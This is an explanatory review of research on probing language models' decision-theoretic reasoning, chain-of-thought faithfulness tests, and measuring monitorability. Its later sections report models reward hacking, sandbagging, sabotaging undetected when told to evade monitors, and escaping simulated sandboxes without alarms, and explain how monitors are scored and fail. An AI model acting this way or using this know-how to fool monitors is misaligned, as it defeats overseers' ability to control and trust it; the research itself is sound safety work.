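In the main version of Kimi's training game, T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, so the threshold is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. At p = 0.6, cooperating is worth 0.2 and defecting is worth 0.8. At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting is worth 0.2.

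CDT recommends defecting at every p. A model that merely recognises the puzzle also ignores p, and gives whichever answer it has learned.

The prompt has to specify what happens when the copies choose differently. Kundu and colleagues found that models which treated a similarity score as a probability of matching usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Under that assumption, defecting always earns 0 and cooperating earns 2p − 1 on average, so the threshold for cooperating falls to 0.5. A model that cooperates at 0.6 might therefore be applying EDT correctly to a slightly different game. In a few answers, the model assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice, as the derivation above requires.

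### Swapping p between two runs

This test is an illustration, since no published study appears to have swapped a model's internal representation of p. Kundu and colleagues came closest by varying both the stated similarity and the payoffs. They found that models adapted to the payoffs much as the study's mathematical model predicts, especially at higher reasoning effort, but their evidence is limited to the models' choices and written reasoning.

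A researcher would begin in the same way, by posing the game with many values of p and several sets of payoffs. If the model's choice never depends on p, the evidential hypothesis fails. If it does, the researcher would find activations that encode p and copy them from a run with p = 0.9 into a run with p = 0.6, and vice versa.

Changing the payoffs makes the test much harder to pass by accident. Some of Kimi's prompts raised T to 10, which moves the threshold to 11/12, or about 0.92. Raising R to 9 as well lowers it to 11/20, or 0.55. Defecting still dominates in both games. The table assumes that the copied activations come from a game with the original payoffs and that P and S never change.

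| Game receiving the swap | Threshold | p in prompt | p copied in | Evidential rule | Causal rule | Stock answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2, R = 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Switches to cooperating | Defects | Unchanged |
| T = 2, R = 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Switches to defecting | Defects | Unchanged |
| T = 10, R = 1 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Still defects | Defects | Unchanged |
| T = 10, R = 9 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Still cooperates | Defects | Unchanged |

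The two rows in which an evidential model does not switch are as important as the two in which it does. An evidential model cooperates in the original game at p = 0.9, so the activations copied from that game might contain the decision to cooperate instead of p. If they do, the model would cooperate in the third game too. If they contain only p, it would compare 0.9 with 0.92 and defect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes the general point that several interventions can all change a model's behaviour but support different conclusions about its computation.

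The table cannot distinguish a model that computes CDT from one that gives a stock answer of "defect". To tell them apart, the researcher has to change something that CDT's answer depends on. Suppose one version of the game fines every defector 2 points, so that T = 0 and P = −2. Cooperating now scores 1 point more than defecting, whatever the other copy does. If the researcher copies the model's internal representation of the fine into its run on the original game, a model that calculates causally should start to cooperate, while a model with a stock answer should keep defecting.

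A model might also use rough cues that give the same answers as EDT in easy cases. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open-weight models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. A model could convert both to the same unit and compare them, or it could weigh two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and dropped sharply when they were close. In one small model, the two cues explained 76% of the variation in its preferences between similar lengths, compared with 2% for the true difference in length. Changing the activations aligned with the cues also shifted answers more effectively than changing those aligned with the alternatives.

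In the copy game, a model could treat a high p as a reason to cooperate and a large T as a reason not to, without calculating expected values. Such a model could pass both swaps in the original game. It would be more likely to fail near the threshold, or when the cues conflict, as they do when p is 0.9 and T is 10.

### Information that a model does not use

A probe might read p from the activations almost perfectly even if p has no effect on the choice. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, since probes detect correlations and the network may not use a quantity that correlates with its activations.

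*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model's activations encode how uncertain it is about its next token. The researchers then altered the activations to encode more or less uncertainty. If the model relied on this encoding, its actual uncertainty should have changed by about the same amount, but it changed by only 1% to 4% of that amount. By contrast, altering the model's representation of surprise had roughly the full effect. Similarly, in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model playing a board game fully represented whether X or O was to move, but this representation did not by itself drive the move.

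However, a model may use a quantity even if pushing its activations along the direction a probe finds for it doesn't change the model's behaviour, because a different direction may work better for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the best direction in activation space for detecting a concept with the best direction for steering with it. The paper tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, at ten layers each, and the two directions differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of concept, model and layer.

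Interchange interventions avoid part of this problem because they insert activations that the network itself produced. A probe can still suggest where to look, but being able to read p from the activations would show only that the model has the information EDT needs. Evidence that the model uses p as EDT does has to come from swaps like those in the table. The influence of p on the model's choice may also be partial. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), for instance, reports that models' internal beliefs about their opponents affect their actions only weakly.

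### When more than one algorithm fits

A model that passes every swap in the table might calculate the two expected values and compare them, or it might calculate the threshold from the payoffs and compare p with that. Both algorithms make the same choice in every game and respond to a swapped p in the same way.

An experiment on the intermediate steps could distinguish a model that compares expected values from one that compares p with a threshold. At p = 0.95, cooperating is worth 0.9. If the researcher copies that value into a run at p = 0.6, where defecting is worth 0.8, a model that compares expected values should cooperate. A model that uses a threshold has no such value to copy.

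In practice there may be far more candidates. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Larger networks had more matches on average, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Language models are large and learn many tasks, so it is hard to say whether they would have more matches or fewer. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale has to show why it would.

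In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove the stronger result that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they can use any function, however complicated, to translate activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on a grammatical task with language models whose parameters were still random. Those models could not do the task, so the accuracy must have come from the translation.

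The usual remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as the rotation in distributed alignment search. The proof does not cover linear translations, but they may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly. In the copy game, a researcher could learn the rotation on the original payoffs and then test it, unchanged, on the other payoffs. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how high a score the search can produce when the network has learned nothing.

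In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject a "One True Decomposition" of a network. They would judge explanations by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they accept that different purposes call for different explanations. That seems right for the choice between comparing expected values and comparing p with a threshold, since either would justify calling the model's rule evidential. Accepting more than one explanation is less reassuring if an evidential calculation and a stock answer both fit the data, because they imply different choices when the payoffs change.

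Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the steps of an explanation to match the network's internal steps, so matching its outputs is not enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of how to get closer to meeting this requirement. Two components each copy an input, and the output is on if either component is on. With one component switched off, the other still gives the right output, so each looks like a complete explanation, and we cannot choose between them by preferring the simplest. Setting each component separately to a value it would not otherwise have shows that both affect the output. The example is easy because its designers knew which interventions to try. A language model could likewise have one pathway that recalls the usual answer to a puzzle and another that calculates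 it, and a researcher who found only one would misdescribe the model.

### Calculations in the written text

If a model writes "0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8" before choosing, the important variables may be in its text, where a search of the activations during the prompt would miss them. Or the written sum might have no effect on the choice. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examined models deciding whether to use a tool, and was motivated by the possibility that their visible reasoning justifies a decision they have already encoded internally.

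Causal abstraction can handle both cases, because its variables don't have to be activations. The researcher can stop the model partway through its reasoning, change the written 0.8 to 0.1, and let it continue. If the choice follows the altered figure, the written arithmetic is part of the mechanism. The researcher can also ask for an immediate answer, to see whether p affects the choice when the model can't write out its reasoning.

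Written reasoning makes it harder to swap p in the activations. The prompt still contains 0.6, so a model that has received the activations for 0.9 could retrieve 0.6 from the prompt, write it down, and calculate from that. The researcher would have to replace p at every position and layer from which the model might retrieve it at later tokens.

### Mixed rules

All this assumes that the model has one rule, but its reasoning can contain several. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, the report of the Kimi experiment, reprints an answer from the first step of training. The answer begins with the causal argument that "slash" is better whatever the other vendor does. It then gives the evidential argument that identical instances will choose alike, so Kimi should "hold", and goes back and forth between the two. It also includes a remark that many similar puzzles for language models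 are designed to elicit cooperation. Kimi finally chooses "hold".

If the computation is as mixed as the text, each hypothesis would fit some of the runs, and its interchange accuracy would be middling. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) handle such cases by looking for groups of inputs within which nearly all swaps work. In one test, they trained a 12-layer network to compute "(A and B) or C". Some of its activations seemed to encode the answer, but with an interchange accuracy of only 0.78. The swaps worked mainly among inputs for which "A and B" was false. For those inputs, the answer depends only on C, so activations that encode only C look as if they encode the whole answer.

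Li and colleagues also train a classifier to predict which group a new input will belong to, because researchers can easily find a group of successes after the fact. For decision problems, the groups might be games with copies and games with predictors, or prompts that mention LessWrong and prompts that do not. If no sizeable group emerges, the model may have no consistent rule, or the researcher may have tested the wrong algorithms.

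### Telling EDT from FDT

The swaps in the table cannot show that a model follows EDT rather than FDT, since FDT can also favour cooperating with a copy. It is less clear what FDT recommends when chance affects each copy's output. One commenter on the Kimi experiment generally prefers FDT but thinks FDT should probably recommend defecting in that game.

A better test would vary why the choices or predictions match. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) represents Newcomb's problem as a diagram in which the agent's decision theory can influence the prediction, and finds that the size of this influence is crucial when comparing theories. A predictor who observes the agent's neural activity relies on something its decision theory affects, whereas one who knows only the agent's age, sex and education relies on facts that may shape its decision theory but do not result from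 it.

Suppose both predictors are right 90% of the time, and the agent does not know what its own age, sex and education suggest about its choice. EDT recommends one box in both cases. FDT recommends one box against the predictor who observes neural activity, but two boxes against the one who uses age, sex and education, because that predictor's guess would have been the same if the agent's procedure had produced a different output. A researcher could therefore keep the stated accuracy fixed and swap the model's internal representation of how the predictor works. The choice should change if the model follows FDT and stay the same if it follows EDT.

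Answers to the famous puzzles are a poor substitute for this test. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal survey, reports that the major models take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion. ("Thirder" refers to an unrelated puzzle about probability.) Those answers fit FDT but not standard EDT. However, the models may be recalling both answers, and evidential theorists who accept a defence like Eells's would also smoke.

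## How do researchers test whether written reasoning is faithful?

Swapping activations between runs requires access to a model's internals and a hypothesis about what they encode. Many tests of faithfulness need neither, so outsiders can run them on models they can only query. But these tests can't compare the written reasoning directly with the model's computation, because nobody knows what that computation was. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore describes the existing measures as proxies. Each one checks for something that should happen if the reasoning is faithful.

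Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways that written reasoning can mislead a reader. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words reveal little about that computation. Or it may encode information in word choices that a reader would not notice. No single test detects all of these, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading AI company publishes a full set of tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra suggests that its reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models.

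### Hint tests

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reprints some typical cues. One reads "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C." Others place the answer in the question's metadata or in code that appears to grade the response.

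Turpin and colleagues introduced the method of adding a cue to a prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, they found that cues swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues made this the standard test of reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

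The details of the count matter. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to wrong answers and includes only questions that the model gets right without help, so that a switch is more likely to come from the hint than from the model's own confusion. Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly. With the hints added, it switches to the hinted answer on 60 of the 150, and in 45 of those cases its reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence:

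Mention rate = 45 / 60 = 75%

The test excludes the 90 questions on which the model kept its answer, so a model that rarely follows hints provides few cases to measure. This is increasingly a problem with strong models.

In the largest recent test, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. How often models mentioned the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also depended on the type of hint, with models mentioning hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time. Young cites a larger gap from an earlier study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than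 2% of the time.

Part of the variation comes from how researchers classify the cases. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall mention rate varied by 12.9 percentage points depending on the method. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore come entirely from the classification method rather than from any difference between the models.

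Even a perfectly marked test does not reveal what the model computed. Imagine two models that both mention hints 75% of the time. Researchers can mix prompts and reasoning from different runs and record the probability that each model then gives to the hinted answer:

| Prompt | Reasoning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without hint | Written without hint | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With hint | Written without hint | 0.60 | 0.15 |
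| Without hint | Written with hint | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Model A takes the answer almost directly from the prompt. The hint raises the answer's probability by 0.50 when the reasoning is held fixed, and the changed reasoning alone adds only 0.05. In model B the figures are reversed, so the hint works mainly by changing what the model writes. Both models may mention equally often that a professor favours C. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) apply this technique, called causal mediation analysis, to real models. They say a hint test measures whether a model reports its sensitivity to one known influence, which is useful but narrower than faithfulness.

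### Changing the reasoning text

A second family of tests intervenes on the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models in 2023 and found that the influence of the text on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe the four usual versions:

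| Test | What the researcher does | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer | The answer changes |
| Adding a mistake | Inserts an error and lets the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same |

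Researchers interpret a changed answer the opposite way in paraphrasing tests, because these tests look for hidden content. If rewording the text without altering its meaning changes the answer, something other than the meaning was affecting the answer.

Results from the other three are hard to interpret. If a model gives the same answer with half its reasoning missing, it may have decided early. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer. But the model may also have redone the missing steps in its activations, so the deleted text could have described them accurately. If the answer changes, the cause may be that text cut off mid-sentence is unlike anything in the model's training.

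Researchers can also train the model to forget the knowledge behind one written step, then check whether its answer changes. Sun and colleagues compared this method with the others by training three small open-weight models to score better on one test at a time. If all the tests measured the same property, improving on one should improve scores on the rest. Training on one text intervention improved the score on another in only 45 of 72 comparisons on a set of science questions and 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions. Training on the forgetting test improved scores on other tests more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons. A claim that a model's reasoning has become more faithful therefore means little unless it specifies which test was used.

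### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Counterfactual simulation tests whether a model's explanation helps predict what the model will do next time, which is usually why people want an explanation. A model answers a question and explains its answer. Researchers then choose a similar question and ask an observer, usually another model, to forecast the first model's answer to it. The observer forecasts the answer once after seeing only the original question and answer, and again after also reading the explanation.

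Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the improvement into a score called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. A score of 100% means that the observer forecasts perfectly, and a negative score means that the explanations make the forecasts less accurate.

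Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. In most pairs, the model judged something about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and the second question changed at most two details. Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, with gains between 11% and 37%. The result held when observers read the chain of thought instead of an explanation written for users. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also reported positive results, with both people and models as observers.

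An explanation led all five observers to the wrong forecast in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a vehicle should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven subjects, at 6%, and they resemble decision-theory problems more closely than medical records do.

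A positive gain is also weaker evidence about the model's computation than it appears. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and it fell less for the other families. The drop suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But most of the gain came from having a sensible argument for the answer, which any capable model could write.

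In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied NSG to the chains of thought of three small reasoning models and found another weakness. The average gains were 30% to 38%. Yet reading the reasoning made observers 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate in cases where the changed question led the model to change its answer, which is when an observer most needs to know what the answer depends on.

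The score can also fall for reasons other than the text, such as inconsistent answers. If a model answers a question one way 60% of the time and the other way 40%, no observer can expect to predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained the models to reason more briefly, the gain fell in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models' answers became less consistent.

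The good results do not extend to every kind of question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts and found that the explanations of two Qwen models did not help observers. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

### Checking the tests against known reasons

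All these tests rest on assumptions about what faithful reasoning would do. To check those assumptions, researchers need cases in which they already know why the model gave its answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) constructed such cases and tested several metrics against them. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports that metrics based on disturbing the text did worse than chance. Such a metric gave unfaithful reasoning a higher score than faithful reasoning more than half the time. This fault is more serious than noise, because collecting more data would reduce noise but would make researchers more confident of the wrong ranking.

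Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, show how to build test cases where the reason for a model's answer is known. They take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and edit two copies of a model so that one treats her as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. Both copies answer no, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good faithfulness metric should rate "she is a researcher" as more faithful than "she is a lawyer".

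Zaman and Srivastava tested seven faithfulness metrics on four tasks with two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. None beat chance on every task with both models. On fact-checking questions, the filler test picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time with one model and 28% with the other. Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric and beat chance in five of eight trials. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, no metric did significantly better than chance.

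Some of these failures may be due to the test cases rather than the metrics. Zaman and Srivastava made most of their edits by adding statements to the prompt, and the edits often failed on one of the four tasks. They also wrote most of the explanations themselves. Simulatability scored close to zero, but they used a yes-or-no version that often gives both explanations the same score, and they counted ties as failures. We can therefore infer little from that result about NSG, which averages over thousands of forecasts. Versions of Qwen with up to 72 billion parameters showed no clear improvement, though nobody has run this check on a frontier-scale model.

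Angdembay and colleagues compared metrics with human judgements, using 1,304 pieces of reasoning that annotators had labelled. One metric removes one step at a time and counts reasoning as more faithful if the answer depends on the missing step. It ranked a faithful piece above an unfaithful one only 35% of the time. They suggest the ranking is reversed because a model that has really solved a problem can recover its answer when a step is missing, whereas an answer that came from a hint or a guess may depend on the exact text written to support it.

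The best performer, at 78%, was a language model that just read the reasoning and judged it. But 69% of the unfaithful reasoning led to wrong answers, so knowing only whether the answer was right would have given 70%. On wrong answers alone, no other metric was detectably better than chance. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, since annotators see the text and not the computation. However, the reversal also appeared in a separate set of cases where the researchers had used hints to establish what the answer depended on.

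### Is reasoning text a record of thought?

Some researchers think these difficulties come from mistakenly expecting the text before an answer to be a record of thinking. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people should stop treating it as one. A word like "aha" looks like a sudden insight, but the model may simply be imitating the style of the human writing it learned from.

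Kambhampati and colleagues draw their main evidence from small transformers trained to find paths through mazes. The training examples included the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve each maze. In one experiment, the researchers swapped these steps between examples, so that every solution came with the steps for a different maze. Models trained on swapped steps solved mazes as well as models trained on the correct ones, and sometimes better. Accuracy dropped only when the training set mixed correct and swapped steps. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern helps a model whether or not it means anything. They also describe a study in which seeing a model's reasoning made people trust its answers more, even when the answers were wrong.

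The maze experiment shows that reasoning text can help a model for reasons unrelated to its meaning, but not that this is typical. The models were small, and their reasoning text was a formal list of search steps, not an argument in English. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model cannot do the task without it.

Zaman and Srivastava reply to the sceptics that reasoning can contribute causally to an answer without being complete. In their mediation experiments, they took reasoning that was written under the professor hint but never mentioned the professor, and gave it to the model with the hint removed from the prompt. The text still raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three of the small models they first tested, so it was not just a justification after the fact. When the hint was in the question's metadata,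 however, it mostly affected the answer directly rather than through the written reasoning. They consider it natural for a model to omit a hint when it compresses a large computation into a few sentences.

They also asked the models to answer each question many times. In one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the professor hint approached 90%, which they take as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is less persuasive, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would reach about the same figure. Their better evidence is that extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention for the other kinds of hint.

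The two positions are closer than they sound. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the text improves answers, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all reasoning is faithful. They disagree about whether a reader who takes the words in their ordinary sense will learn what the answer depends on. Mediation analysis cannot settle this, because it shows that the hint influences the answer through the text, but not that a reader could detect that influence by reading it.

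Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that claims about what a model computed and claims about what a reader can find in its reasoning need separate evidence. In the first of their two case studies, a model looked for security flaws in code. Removing an internal direction linked to identifying flaws changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning step reflected something the model used. Yet a jury of three other models, which saw the reasoning and the correct answer, matched human gradings of the analyses only 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%.

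In the second study, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint from an authority had changed. This success was not evidence about the reasoning, since a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Seven analyses of the model's internals also failed to isolate a compact mechanism. Li and colleagues want researchers to state which property they are claiming and which steps in the argument they have tested.

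### A model that one-boxes and gives an evidential argument

Suppose a model takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cites evidential expected values of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. In a hint test, researchers might add to the prompt that a Stanford professor recommends taking both boxes. If the model still takes one, the test has no result. If it switches and mentions the professor, researchers learn that authority can override its argument, but not what led it to take one box before. Claude Fable 5 changed its answer when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers, and that change is hard to interpret for the same reason.

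Researchers could use a text intervention to change the written $990,000 to $9,000. If the model then switched to two boxes, that would show that the figure matters, but not which theory the model follows, since FDT also gives $990,000. If the model still takes one box, it may have recalled the usual answer or recalculated the figure from the prompt.

Simulation is more informative, because the researcher can choose follow-up questions on which the theories disagree. In the termite letter, for example, EDT recommends paying and FDT recommends refusing. An observer who had seen only that the model took one box could not tell whether it would pay, but one who had also read its evidential argument would expect it to. If the model refuses, the argument was misleading, however well it explained the first choice. If the model pays, the observer's prediction was correct, though the model may only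 have recalled EDT's answer to a known puzzle. Correct predictions on newly invented problems would better support the evidential description of the model's choices, but they would not identify the algorithm behind those choices.

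## How is monitorability measured, and is it declining?

People who run AI agents may not need to identify the algorithm behind a model's choices. They mostly want to know whether an agent is about to cheat, leak data or break something, and they can act on a reliable warning without knowing what computation triggered it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accordingly defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is usually another language model. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it typically reviews both the agent's actions and its chain of thought.

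In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) explain why monitorability requires less than faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its text omits part of the computation, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow the reasoning. Monitoring fails when information the monitor needs is missing from the text, or when the monitor cannot interpret that information. Guan and colleagues care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring, because they consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure.

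### Reasoning that a model has to write down

The case for monitoring reasoning comes largely from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere. The paper points out that developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding good final answers, without grading the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things that training has removed from the answers. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

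Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write down its reasoning: necessity and propensity. Necessity arises because a transformer has a limited number of layers, so it has to write out intermediate steps in long calculations. They add the empirical claim that people can by default understand this text, because models learned from human writing and tend to use words as people do. Propensity is a habit of writing out reasoning even when the task doesn't require it, as models often do on easier tasks. A monitor can still catch misbehaviour in reasoning written out of habit, but the habit might disappear with further training or when a model detects that somebody is reading.

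A harmless-looking chain of thought gives little reassurance if the task was easy, because the model could have done any harmful reasoning in its activations. If the task was hard, some of the reasoning must be in the text, but the incriminating part might not be.

Korbak and colleagues warned that monitorability could be fragile. Heavy training on outcomes alone might let a model's written reasoning drift from readable English, grading the reasoning might teach models to write reasoning that scores well, and new architectures might let models reason at length in their activations. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

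OpenAI has already run into one of these dangers by accident. It discovered that it had graded the chain of thought while training some of its released models, and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely agrees. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused about deploying the models.

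### Scoring a monitor

The evaluation suite that Guan and colleagues describe contains three types of test:

| Test | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the prompt affected the model's behaviour | Did a hint lead the model to give a wrong answer? |
| Process | How the model reached its answer | Which method did it use on a competition maths problem? |
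| Outcome-property | Whether the result has a certain property | Did the model cheat on a coding task that has no honest solution? |

The score, called g-mean², is the product of two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly leaves alone. Suppose an agent cheats in 40 of 100 runs. The monitor flags 32 of these, and also flags 6 of the 60 honest runs:

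True-positive rate = 32 / 40 = 0.80

True-negative rate = 54 / 60 = 0.90

g-mean² = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because its true-negative rate is 0, and one that flags no runs also scores 0. Flagging runs at random gets at most 0.25. Accuracy would be more misleading, because if only 5 runs in 100 involved cheating, a monitor that flagged none would be right 95% of the time.

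Intervention tests need more care, because researchers have to establish that the change to the prompt had any effect. Guan and colleagues saw the score on a test of whether monitors could detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) fall late in a training run. The model had nearly stopped sandbagging, but the falling score made it look as if it was learning to hide it. Many of its remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, and the monitor was marked down for finding no sign of sandbagging in them.

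To solve this, they split the data. They ran each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, then used 18 runs of each kind to decide whether the change had a real effect and calculated the score from the other 12. If wrong answers rose from 5 in 18 to 8 in 18, for example, the effect would be 17 percentage points, but chance alone commonly produces differences of about 16 points in samples this small, so they would drop that problem. If fewer than 10% of the problems remained, they reported no score, and under this rule the apparent decline disappeared.

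### Direct measurements

A monitor can score highly even if the reasoning text adds nothing, since the agent's actions may reveal everything the monitor needs. Running the monitor with and without the text shows how much the text helps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in collaboration with OpenAI, using agents that tried to complete side tasks unnoticed. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that seeing GPT-5's reasoning raised monitors' detection rate by more than 50 percentage points.

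Access to the model's reasoning improved monitoring much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that reasoning, which may have left out the revealing parts. But monitors also caught Sonnet 4.5 very often from its actions alone, so there was little room for the summaries to improve detection. A small gain can therefore mean either that the reasoning is uninformative or that the agent is easy to catch without it.

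The evidence of decline is more recent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and inferred that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

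AISI's evidence covers several companies. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

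*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports some of AISI's figures. In one test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model AISI tested, whose developer it did not name.

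The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of all its runs. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of the total (0.36 × 0.45). AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Most importantly, the monitor had access only to actions, so the result directly measures how well a monitor can do without the chain of thought and is not evidence about what Mythos 5.2's reasoning would have revealed.

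### Control over the reasoning text

Because direct tests take a lot of resources and are easy to misread, researchers also track how well models can control their chain of thought and how well they can solve problems without writing any reasoning. Both abilities would make monitoring harder, but they are proxies, since a model may have an ability and never use it to avoid a monitor.

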